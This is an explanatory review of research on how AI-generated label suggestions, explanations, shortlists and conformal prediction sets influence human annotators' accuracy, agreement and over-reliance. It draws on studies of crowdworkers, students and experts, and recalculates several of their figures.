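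The time data partly fit this explanation. Labellers spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), and total time had almost no linear correlation with accuracy. But when Beck divided people into quarters by speed, the fastest quarter missed about ten percentage points more of the errors than the next-fastest quarter, and people slower than that did only slightly better than the next-fastest. A project could therefore gain something by screening out people who rush, but not much by slowing everyone else down.

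### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people about AI and automation, using six questions answered on a seven-point scale. They presented the labelling job as unrelated so that the survey would not make people wary. Those who disliked AI caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

In Beck's regression, a baseline labeller with above-median enthusiasm for AI has an undercorrection rate of 39%, compared with 32% for a more sceptical one. The enthusiast's overcorrection rate is slightly lower, at 35% compared with 37%. On seven screens with four errors, these rates make the enthusiast about three percentage points less accurate.

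The sceptics' advantage depends on the AI making so many errors. They are 7.3 points more accurate than the enthusiasts where a suggestion is wrong and 2.7 points less accurate where it is right, so they are more accurate overall only if the suggestions are right less than about 73% of the time. If the AI were right on 90% of items and people behaved as they did here, the enthusiasts would be more accurate by nearly two points. Sceptics would still catch more errors, which matters most if a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary correction. Choosing sceptical labellers is doubtful as a general rule, but it is good advice for a project that has a poor model or can send every rejected suggestion to a second person.

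Of the 2,784 labellers, only 1,230 (44%) had taken the survey. Fewer respondents returned than the researchers had hoped, so they filled the remaining places with people from the same crowdwork platform who had not taken it. These newcomers accepted wrong suggestions about as often as the enthusiasts did. They may have liked AI too, or they may have differed in some other way from people who return for a second task. Researchers also cannot assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics' results may reflect that they are more careful people rather than their view of AI.

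The earlier regression gives little support to Beck and colleagues' claim that attitudes are the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The difference in undercorrection between the fastest quarter of labellers and everyone else is larger than the difference between sceptics and enthusiasts, and the difference between Black and Asian American labellers is more than twice as large on the regression's scale. A large difference between two groups doesn't necessarily make a strong predictor across the whole sample, but it is far from obvious that attitudes rank first.

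### The missing unaided group

All eight conditions included AI suggestions, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that no group read the tables without them. This limits every conclusion about whether suggestions help, because the experiment measured labellers' accuracy on right and wrong suggestions but not how accurate they would have been alone. Labellers who missed the rule-based errors may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have misread the rules and would have given the same wrong value without a suggestion.

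For the same reason, the study cannot establish over-reliance. The 2025 abstract describes the enthusiasts as showing "dangerous overreliance". In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write that the enthusiasts accepted incorrect suggestions more often, which is as much as the data can show. The experiment does support a comparison between ways of presenting suggestions, because it assigned labellers to the eight conditions at random.

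### Labels with and without explanations

In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers label texts in one of three ways: with no assistance, with a language model's label on screen, or with the label and the model's explanation of it. One task was to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first. Another was to identify a text's position on an issue.

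On the sentence pairs, people were most accurate when they saw both label and explanation. On the second task, none of the differences was statistically significant. Megagon Labs, the company behind the research, also reports the results separately for items the model had got right and items it had got wrong:

| | Adding the label | Adding an explanation to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | People more accurate | People more accurate still |
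| Model wrong | People less accurate | No difference |

Wrong labels made the crowdworkers less accurate, and adding an explanation made this neither better nor worse. There was no sign that bad arguments exposed the wrong answers or that fluent ones made them more convincing. If people are going to see the label anyway, these results favour adding the explanation, because it helps on the items the model gets right and doesn't lower accuracy on the others, though it does take time to read.

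A separate question is whether people should see the label at all, and on this, parts of the workflow that Wang and colleagues designed conflict with each other. A language model labels every item and explains each label. A second model, the verifier, then scores how likely each label is to be right, using features of the text, the label and the explanation. People re-label only the items with the lowest scores. The verifier was better at finding wrong labels than the usual method, which uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own answers.

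A good verifier therefore sends people the items where the model's label is least reliable, and those are also the items where seeing the label does the most harm. The hypothetical labeller who scores 75% alone gains from suggestions only if the model is right on at least 64% of items. If the model is right on 85% of the whole dataset but on only half the items the verifier selects, this labeller would score 7.5 points lower on the selected items with suggestions than without them.

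The remedy is to let the verifier choose the items and to hide the suggested label until the person has answered. *WhoSaidIt* came close to this. Its annotators judged first, and an expert then re-labelled a set that concentrated on items where the annotators and the model disagreed. But the annotators had already labelled more than 10,000 items unaided, so this approach loses the time saved by having the model go first.

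The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, which makes their suggestions more useful on average. But they may also write more convincing explanations for their remaining mistakes, in which case the "no difference" in the table would become a loss. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with current models.

### An explanation without the label

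If wrong labels are what mislead labellers, one could show the explanation without the label. Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Closing the Loop* with advertising on Instagram. Their labellers read captions by American influencers and decided whether each post was sponsored, that is, whether the influencer was promoting something in return for money or other benefits. The question has a right answer in principle, because a company either rewarded the influencer or did not, but a labeller who sees only the caption has to infer it.

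The explanations came from GPT-3.5, a language model several generations old. Each listed clues from the caption, such as a brand name, followed by a sentence or two of reasoning. GPT-3.5 also classified every post, but the labellers did not see its classifications. Eleven volunteers labelled the same 200 posts. Seven worked without explanations and eight with them, including four who did both.

Labellers who saw explanations agreed more. All of them gave the same label on about 54% of posts, compared with about 46% without explanations, even though the group with explanations had one more person. The lowest agreement between any two people rose from 66% to 73%. Bertaglia and colleagues also report better accuracy, but they could measure it only on posts that openly disclosed an advertisement with a tag such as "#ad". Accuracy on those posts rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, which is consistent with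 an increase from 29 to 30 correctly labelled posts out of 32. A difference of one post is not evidence of better labels, and people need help least with openly tagged advertisements.

Hiding the label did not keep the model's verdict from the labellers. An explanation that a discount code indicates a partnership leaves little doubt about the conclusion. The researchers compared the majority label in each group with GPT-3.5's hidden classification:

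| | Agreement with hidden label, no explanations | Agreement with hidden label, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All labellers | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Legal experts | 77.5% | 92.0% |
| Four people who did both | 78.5% | 87.0% |

The third row is the most informative because the same people appear in both columns. Their agreement with the hidden label rose by 8.5 points while the share of posts they called sponsored rose by only 1.4, so they were not just calling more posts advertisements. But they labelled the same posts twice, which could explain some of the change. The legal experts changed most, but each column contains only two of them and the pairs differ, so the change may reflect who was in each pair.

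Moving towards the model would improve the labels if the model were right. Bertaglia and colleagues suggest that it might be, because it caught 89% of undisclosed advertisements in their earlier tests. But they had instructed it to lean towards "sponsored" when in doubt. Based on its published scores on a test set of 1,283 posts, it also called about 48% of the ordinary posts sponsored and was right on about 71% of posts overall. These estimates are rough, since the people who labelled the test set often disagreed. Still, labellers who follow a model like this will find more hidden advertisements but also wrongly accuse more influencers.

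The share of posts that labellers called sponsored rose from 54.6% to 59.8% when they were shown explanations. The researchers estimated from law students' earlier labels that about 65% really were sponsored, so the labellers may have moved closer to the truth, but they may equally have adopted the model's bias. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions also shift the distribution of labels towards the model's own on subjective tasks.

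Seven of the eight volunteers who used the explanations felt more confident. All eight named the highlighted words as helpful, but only three named the reasoning. Bertaglia and colleagues conclude that a simpler tool that marks the important words might work as well. It might also reveal less of the suggested answer, because highlighting a brand name points out evidence without interpreting it, but the study did not test highlighting by itself.

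Agreement and confidence both rose, but this doesn't show whether the labels got better. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) recommend checking labels against something outside the labelling process. For sponsored posts, that would mean using captions for which researchers know from contracts or payments whether the influencer received anything.

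## Reviewing AI suggestions where several answers are defensible

Whether a company paid for a post has a correct answer even when the labeller cannot see it, but many labelling questions have no single correct answer. Suppose someone in a group discussion says, "I read up on it and my doctor agreed, so I got the shot." One careful reader might decide that the speaker relied on evidence, and another that the speaker trusted a doctor. Neither label is plainly wrong, so it is hard to say when following an AI suggestion becomes over-reliance. Researchers can still measure how much suggestions change the labels and how much those changes affect the conclusions people draw.

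In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara did this with 410 crowdworkers (350 according to the published abstract) and over 7,000 annotations.

### Four displays for the same quotes

The main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York in 2022, in which residents talked about Covid-19 and their decisions about vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook (a list of labels with definitions) of 20 labels, such as "getting back to normal" and "mistrust or skepticism". A quote could have several labels or none. Each crowdworker saw one of four displays:

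- The control group saw the quote and the codebook's labels, with no suggestions.
- A second group also saw the words "Suggested tags" and a list of labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the quote.
- A third group saw the same list, marked as coming from AI.
- A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form.

Five people labelled each quote under each display, and a label counted if at least three of the five gave it. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the plain text display, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, and once with a codebook of 41 labels and 200 quotes from conversations in Boston.

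The suggestions saved no time. On the New York quotes, labelling took 54 seconds per item in the control group, 66 with highlighted labels, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's text suggestions and 91 with Llama's. Part of the increase comes from an extra question in which the assisted groups rated the suggestions. If answering it took about 12 seconds, the highlighted labels did not change labelling time. The extra question doesn't explain why text suggestions took longer than highlighted ones, since both groups answered it. People may have needed the extra time to find each suggested label in the form.

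All the assisted groups in the New York experiment reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task and the community. Their performance on check questions did not change significantly, and the failure rate across all conditions was 11.6%. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers had picked check questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot agreed. Such questions can identify people who are not reading, but they cannot show whether people defer to the model in doubtful cases.

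### How far the labels moved

To measure the influence of the suggestions, the researchers took the labels GPT-4 had chosen for each quote and calculated the share that the crowd also gave:

| Labellers who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions on screen |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three displays, so which display people saw mattered much less than whether they saw suggestions at all. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, although in the emissions experiment people's attitudes to AI predicted how often they rejected its suggestions. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity, with 38% of the suggested labels given by all five people.

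A majority vote magnifies the model's influence here, because voting averages out mistakes that people make separately but not a push that they all receive. If each of five people independently has a 40% chance of choosing the suggested label, at least three of them will choose it 32% of the time. If seeing the suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority will choose that label 84% of the time, so a 30-point rise for individuals becomes a 52-point rise for the group.

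The models' measured performance rose too. For each label, the researchers calculated an F1 score, which is 1 when model and crowd give the label to exactly the same quotes and 0 when they never coincide:

F1 = 2 × quotes to which both gave the label / (quotes to which the crowd gave it + quotes to which the model gave it)

GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when scored against unassisted labels. Each model averaged 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. Berzak and colleagues found the same inflation with parsers, on a smaller scale. People did not accept every suggestion, however. GPT-4's score for "unmet community needs" rose only from 0.45 to 0.55, while its score for "trust, rapport and relationships" with community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

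### How a moved distribution changes a finding

One of the codebook's labels, "basing decisions on data", is for speakers who considered data, research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. The unassisted majority gave it to four quotes. With text suggestions from GPT-4, the majority gave it to 19. GPT-4's reported scores for this label fit those counts if it had suggested the label for 18 quotes:

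| Labels used as ground truth | Quotes with the label | Of these, suggested by GPT-4 | GPT-4's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 4 | 4 | 8/22 = 0.36 |
| With GPT-4's text suggestions | 19 | 15 | 30/37 = 0.81 |

A health department might use these labels to plan its next vaccination campaign. The codebook lists three personal motives. In the unassisted labels, not wanting to catch the virus comes first with 21 quotes, getting back to normal second with 16, and data third with four, so the department would probably not spend much on explaining the research. In the assisted labels, data ties with getting back to normal for second, and a campaign built on evidence looks sensible. The residents' statements were the same in both cases, and at least three people approved every label.

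The unassisted count may not be better. People choosing from 20 labels overlook some that apply, as the unaided annotators in *WhoSaidIt* often did. GPT-4 may have reminded the labellers of a label they would have accepted on reflection, or it may have applied a looser definition of data. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody asked the labellers why they chose a label or had experts judge the disputed quotes.

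More recent evidence also makes GPT-4's low unassisted score look less bad. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and the three authors, all doctoral students, applied the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did. A crowd majority is therefore a doubtful standard for calling a model wrong, although most of these models are newer than the GPT-4 that made the suggestions in New York.

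Nakamura and colleagues also raised agreement without showing anyone an answer. On one task with vague instructions, they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The students were re-labelling texts they had seen before, which may have helped. But an advantage of a clearer codebook is that anyone can read the rule that produced the agreement and object to it, whereas agreement that comes from a model's suggestions depends on however the model interpreted the task.

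### Students who stayed critical

An earlier study's results are much more favourable to suggestions. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 social science students to label German tweets as unrelated to government measures against the pandemic, neutral about them, supportive or opposed. (This is a different Beck from the one who ran the emissions experiment.) Four experts first labelled 200 tweets, and the researchers trained a small language model on them. Seven students then worked without suggestions, seven saw suggestions from that model, and seven saw suggestions from a version that also learned from their own labels as they worked.

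Each student labelled 200 tweets in two rounds, including 60 from the expert-labelled set as a quality check. The results on those 60 were:

| | Accuracy | Agreement among students (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 |
| Fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| Model that kept learning | 83% | 0.65 |

Students accepted suggestions about as often in the second round as in the first. The rate went from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the learning model. Students also corrected many mistakes that were obvious to a person. For example, the model labelled a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government policy, apparently because it contained the word "measures". In the group with the fixed model, students changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated". The researchers concluded that students could still think critically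 about the suggested labels, though they removed one student from the third group who had accepted almost everything at less than a second per tweet.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the model had been trained on the 60 check tweets. Its suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time in the second group and 94% in the third. The model was right only 68% of the time on expert-labelled tweets held out of training. Nearly all the suggestions students saw on the check tweets were therefore correct, and students who scored 91% would have done better by accepting every one. The fixed model got only about two of the 60 wrong, too few to show what happens when the model errs. Errors were probably common on the other 140 tweets, but those tweets had no ground-truth labels.

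Those 140 tweets do show a shift in the label distribution. Each student had a different random selection from the same pool, so the groups should have found roughly the same mix of opinions. Without suggestions, students marked 128 tweets as supporting the measures and 116 as rejecting them. With suggestions from the fixed model the counts were 152 and 101, and with the learning model 145 and 85. Support rose from 52% of the tweets that took a side to 60% and 63%. A researcher studying public opinion would report a divided country from the first group's labels and a clear majority for the measures from the third's. With only six or seven students in each group, a few unusual readers could have produced some of this difference. But the shift is towards the experts' labels, which the model had been trained on and in which 74% of the tweets that took a side were supportive.

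### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ less in how people behaved than in what the researchers compared. The German acceptance rate of about 70% is the share of suggested labels that individuals accepted, while the 81–87% in New York is the share that a majority approved. The shares approved by at least three, at least four and all five people imply that the average person in New York approved between 65% and 78% of the suggested labels, a range that includes the German students' rates. A steady acceptance rate also doesn't show how many of those labels the students would have given unprompted. Schroeder and colleagues could answer that question because their control group labelled the same quotes.

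The suggestions also came from different sources. The German model had learned from the experts who wrote the guidelines, so its suggestions reflected their interpretation, and the students had little else to guide them. A shift in the students' labels towards the model's can reasonably count as improvement if the project wants the experts' interpretation. GPT-4 received the New York codebook in a prompt but had no examples of how the community workers applied it. A shift towards GPT-4's labels is an improvement only if its interpretation of the codebook is correct. A project can check this by having the people who wrote the codebook label a sample of items before anyone sees a suggestion.

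Another possible explanation is that crowdworkers are easier to sway than students, but expertise does not seem to remove the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.44 without its suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it rose for all four. Unlike the crowdworkers, they also became more than twice as fast, from 96 words a minute to 225 (a figure that excludes one expert who was interrupted). Suggestions may save more time on an hour-long interview than on a short quote, though a study of four people cannot establish that.

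In an earlier stage, the same experts had to create the list of topics. The two who worked alone produced a combined list of 27, while the two who saw GPT-4's list ended up with 12, mostly merging or removing its topics without adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were missing from GPT-4's list in any form. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended strongly even though it covered a small part of the interviews. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, that topic might never have become a label, and checking the labels later would not have revealed the gap.

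### Answering before seeing the suggestion

An obvious remedy is to hide the model's answer until the labeller has given one. This prevents the suggestion from influencing the labeller's first answer, but how labellers use the suggestion once they see it remains an open question.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 crowdworkers, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think. They either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The researchers found no significant differences between these three designs and pooled them in their main analysis.

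The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The middle column is not in the paper but follows approximately from the other two, given that the AI was wrong a quarter of the time:

| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Designs that make people think | 27% | 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the designs that made people think reduced how often people followed it from 64% to 48%, but these people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also followed the AI less when it was right. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and fell by five points on the rest, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. As with the sceptics in the emissions experiment, the net effect would be better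 with a less accurate AI.

The designs had other drawbacks. People found them more complex, and they least liked and trusted the conditions in which they best resisted wrong suggestions. Only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly at the full task (finding both the ingredient and its best replacement) when the AI was wrong. In a project that relies on these designs, some labellers' labels may therefore be more independent of the AI than others'.

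Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the answer-first design with specialists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own. Those who answered first marked 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image.

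But those eight radiologists hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 assessments, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, so they rejected a lot of correct advice. People who have committed to an answer tend to defend it. This matters less for subjective labels than in a clinic, since the aim is often to record how people read a text. But if people never revise their answers, showing them the suggestion afterwards achieves very little.

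Even a labeller's first answer may not be fully independent. Someone who sees the model's label after each item learns how the model applies the codebook and may apply it the same way to the next item. Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect among annotators in two specialist fields in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*. Annotators who received suggestions agreed with one another slightly more than those who did not, and in one field the difference persisted after the suggestions stopped. It is safer to withhold the model's answers until the labeller has finished the whole batch.

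### WhoSaidIt

*WhoSaidIt* goes further and has a different person deal with the disagreements. It comes from Duolingo, whose language-learning app has cartoon characters who speak short sentences. The company needs to know what each sentence implies about its speaker so that, for example, it doesn't have a child character order wine. The labels cover nine attributes, including sex, age group and diet, in 11 languages. Many of the labels are open to dispute. For example, a remark about driving suggests an adult in some countries but could come from a teenager in others.

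The project began with about 195,000 sentences that had old, inconsistent labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled some of them, and the team selected a smaller set in which Claude disagreed with the old labels about twice as often as it agreed. One annotator per language then re-labelled that set without seeing Claude's answers. Finally, a senior expert audited some labels at random, reviewed selected cases where the annotator and Claude disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

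Some of the models' influence remains. Before the re-labelling, GPT-4o had looked for patterns in sample sentences, and experts used its observations to rewrite the guidelines. Under one revision, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer marks the speaker as vegetarian. Experts approved every change, but they were reviewing a model's suggestions, much like the policy experts who started from GPT-4's list of topics. Such guidelines can anchor annotators to a model's interpretation even if they don't see its labels.

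Reviewing disagreements also biases the labels toward the model. Each label is a yes or a no, so whenever the expert overrules the annotator in a disagreement, the label changes to the model's answer. Suppose annotator and model agree on 900 of 1,000 labels, and the expert reviews the other 100 and sides with the model on 40. The model's measured accuracy, which is its rate of agreement with the labels, rises from 90% to 94%. The 40 changes may all be correct. But if annotator and model made the same mistake on 50 of the 900, reviewing disagreements won't find those errors. Only the random audits could, so a project that copies this method should also review a fixed share of the agreements.

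The project had no comparison group that saw the model's answers first, so its results cannot show how much anchoring the procedure prevented. It also had only one annotator per language, so it could not measure agreement between people. The time a project loses by labelling unaided depends on the task. Unaided labelling would have taken no longer on the New York quotes, but the policy experts would have worked at less than half the speed.

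## Shortlists and uncertainty marks in image labelling

Most of the displays described so far showed the labeller one answer without indicating how sure the model was. A display could instead state the model's uncertainty or list several labels that might be right. Either might help people decide when to look more closely.

In two early studies, reported in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) found that people labelled data most accurately when they saw enough context and the system's prediction but not its uncertainty. The studies tested combinations of what existing systems most often show when they ask people to classify data: context (in varying amounts and levels of detail), the system's predicted answer, its uncertainty and a request for feedback. In one study, people labelled sensor recordings of their own activity. In the other,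 they sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were during various work activities, and the researchers compared their answers with the strangers' own.

*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* cites this work as evidence that predictions and uncertainty both helped. The two accounts are compatible if uncertainty helped people who had little other information and stopped helping once they had context and a prediction. This may be because a percentage beside a single answer, which AI fact-checkers also display, gives the labeller reason to doubt the answer but, unlike a shortlist, no alternatives to consider.

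### A shortlist of five labels

*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* tested a shortlist on text, but image labellers face the same difficulty of choosing among many labels. Fifty-four crowdworkers read short messages to a phone company and chose the customer's purpose from 21 labels, such as "Network Complaints" or "Swap Device". Each practised on 21 messages with feedback and then labelled 79 without it.

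Nineteen people saw all the labels in alphabetical order. The other 35 saw a model's five most likely labels, ranked, with a bar and a percentage beside each, and could open the full list. Eighteen of them got suggestions from a weak model trained on 21 labelled messages, and 17 from a stronger one trained on 221.

| | No help | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first label is right | – | 44% | 59% |
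| Right label is among the five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Labellers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Wrong first labels that people accepted | – | 11% | 26% |
| Seconds per message | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

Both assisted groups scored higher than the unassisted group and far higher than the model alone, though only the improvement with the weak model was statistically significant. A model that was wrong more than half the time still helped, which is unusual among the experiments described so far. A shortlist of five labels can be useful even when the first is wrong, because the right label is probably one of the other four.

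The stronger model made fewer mistakes and so should have helped more, but people corrected a smaller share of them. According to the published rates, people accepted about 88% of the weaker model's correct first labels and 90% of the stronger model's. To reach their overall scores, they must have been right on about 72% of the messages where the weaker model's first label was wrong, but on only about 60% of those where the stronger model's was.

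The researchers suspect that people learned to distrust the weak model because it was often wrong at high confidence, while the strong model gave more moderate percentages. Alternatively, the strong model's remaining mistakes may have been on harder messages, which people would get wrong more often even without help. The unassisted group labelled the same 79 messages, so its accuracy on the ones each model got wrong could help separate these explanations, but the paper does not make that comparison.

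Few people limited themselves to the shortlist. They opened the full list on 29% of messages with the weak model and 17% with the strong one, about two or three times as often as the right label was missing from the five suggestions. A message took 16 seconds when people opened the full list and about 8 when they did not. The full list was sorted by probability, so labels changed position from one message to the next, and several people complained that they could not find what they wanted. An alphabetical list beside the five suggestions would have avoided this.

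The interface ranked the labels, hid most of them and displayed percentages, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes helped. Showing five labels is also arbitrary, because a clear message needs only one candidate and an ambiguous one may need ten.

### How a conformal prediction set works

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that varies the length of the list with the model's uncertainty. The person running the project chooses how often the list should contain the right label, say 90% of the time, and the method works out how many labels to show for each item. It needs a model that gives every label a probability, and a calibration set of correctly labelled items that the model did not see in training.

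With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the simplest version goes like this:

1. Run the model on each calibration image and note the probability it gives to the true label.
2. Subtract that probability from one. The result is the image's score, which is low if the model did well and high if it did badly.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
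4. For each new image, keep every label that would have a score of 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new photograph a probability of 60% for wolf, 25% for husky and 10% for malamute, the labeller sees a shortlist of wolf and husky. If it gives 97% for wolf, the shortlist contains only wolf.

The method takes the 90th of the 99 calibration scores, ranked from lowest to highest, so that the set has a 90% chance of containing a new image's true label. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among all 100 images, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A score in that range is no higher than the 90th calibration score, which means the true label is in the set. For n calibration images and a permitted error rate α, the method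 takes the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. An overconfident model has more high scores on the calibration images, which raises the cut-off and lets more labels into the sets. A bad model's lists still contain the correct label 90% of the time, but only because they are long.

However, the guarantee holds only on average across new images, not for each image or category. If a tenth of a project's images were taken at night, the sets could contain the right label for 98% of the daytime images and 18% of the night-time ones and still average 90%. The guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration images. With only 99 of them, a particular project's coverage will typically be about three percentage points above or below the target. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

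The guarantee fails if the new images differ from the calibration images, because a new image's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. A new camera, a snowy month, or an algorithm that sends people only the images the model is least certain about could cause this. If a new image belongs to a category that is missing from the label list, no set can contain its true label. The calibration labels must also be correct. If people made them by correcting the same model's suggestions, the mistakes they missed will make the scores too low and the sets shorter than they should be.

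The simple version also doesn't deal well with very hard images. With a cut-off of 0.15, no set can contain more than six labels, since seven labels at 15% each would add up to more than 100%. If no label reaches 15%, the set is empty, even though a labeller might want the most suggestions for such an image. Other versions add labels in order, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes a cut-off, so the list is longer when the model is less certain.

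### Prediction sets on clear and corrupted photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested adaptive sets of this kind with 599 crowdworkers. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories, and earned $0.25 for each right answer on top of a $4 fee. They saw one of four displays: no predictions, the model's first guess with its probability, its ten likeliest guesses with their probabilities, or a prediction set built for 95% coverage. The sets listed labels in order of likelihood but didn't show probabilities. People could always choose a label that wasn't displayed, and they had a search tool to help them find one.

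Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary, like those the model had learned from. The researchers corrupted the other 12 with blur, frost or snow, at the strongest setting, to imitate conditions the model was not prepared for. They also classed each image as easy or hard for the model, counting it as easy if the model gave the true label a probability of roughly 49% or more.

Short prediction sets worked well on ordinary photographs that were hard for the model. Where the sets averaged eight labels, people who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw ten guesses and 56% for those who saw one, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Where the sets averaged about 51 labels, people who saw them were right only 53% of the time. Nine in ten sets contained the right label in both cases, so the labellers' difficulty was in recognising it. When people got an ordinary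 photograph wrong, the right label had been on the screen 60% of the time for those with prediction sets and 80% of the time for those with ten guesses.

On corrupted photographs that were easy for the model, its first guess was always right, and people were less accurate when given more choice. They scored 90% with one guess, 86% with ten and 80% with the prediction set. People may have done worse with the sets partly because the sets lacked probabilities, which could have directed them to the first label. Comparing sets with and without probabilities would show whether this is true.

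The hard corrupted photographs gave the opposite result. The table shows how often people were right and, in brackets, how often the right label was on display:

| Hard corrupted images | No help | One guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (average 30 labels) | 24% | 17% (0%) | 36% (60%) | 45% (90%) |
| Longer sets (average 91 labels) | 52% | 41% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 51% (90%) |

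In the first row, the sets nearly doubled people's accuracy, while a single guess, which was always wrong, reduced it. In the second row, none of the displays helped. People who saw ten guesses did 22 points worse than people who saw no predictions, a clear case of over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the predictions for images like these, but a project cannot identify them in advance, because classifying an image as hard requires knowing the right answer. Set size is known in advance but is a rough guide at best. Some easy corrupted images had sets averaging 28 labels, about the same as the shorter sets in the table, although the model's first guess was right on all of them.

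Whether sets are better than a single guess therefore depends on how many of the images are hard for the model. On corrupted images, switching from one guess to a set lowered accuracy by about 10 points on easy images and raised it by about 19 on hard ones (averaging the two rows), so sets give higher accuracy if more than about a third of the images are hard. In the experiment half were, and accuracy across all 16 images was 66% with sets, 64% with ten guesses, 63% with one guess and 41% with no help. The model's first guess alone would have scored about 57% on the same mix of images, so people with any of the displays did better than either people or the model alone.

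An ordinary project would have a much easier mix of images. The model's first guess was right on 82.5% of uncorrupted photographs, and for 56% of the ones the researchers held back for testing, the prediction set contained no more than one label. On those images, a prediction set is just a suggestion and can be just as misleading when it is wrong, which it was about 4% of the time. Sets differ from ordinary suggestions only on the rest.

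Some of the detailed results may not generalise. Each row of the table comes from ten photographs, and the statistical analysis allows for differences between people but not between photographs. Oddly, unassisted people did twice as well on the images with longer sets, most likely because those ten photographs happened to be easier for people to recognise. A project also could not count on coverage as high as the experiment's, because the guarantee does not apply to corrupted images. The sets in the experiment contained the right label for about 95% of these images, but the researchers found that about 80% was more typical.

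People misjudged the value of the displays. When asked what they would pay to use the same display for another 16 images, they offered between $1.70 and $1.84 on average, but they had earned only $0.86 to $0.98 more in bonuses than people without help. Those shown prediction sets gained the most but did not offer the most.

### Forbidding answers outside the set

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people were free to ignore the prediction set, but many never did. On the four ordinary photographs, 90% of those who saw prediction sets took every answer from the set. On the 12 corrupted ones, 48% did, although this required staying inside the set 12 times rather than four. People seem to assume that a long list contains the answer. Fewer than 30% of those who saw longer lists used the map of categories to find a better match, compared with 60% of those who saw a single guess.

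Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez's systems show people a prediction set and accept only answers from it. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of the pair's experiments compared this with a version in which people saw the set but could choose any of 16 labels. The restricted version tended to give more accurate labels when the model was well calibrated.

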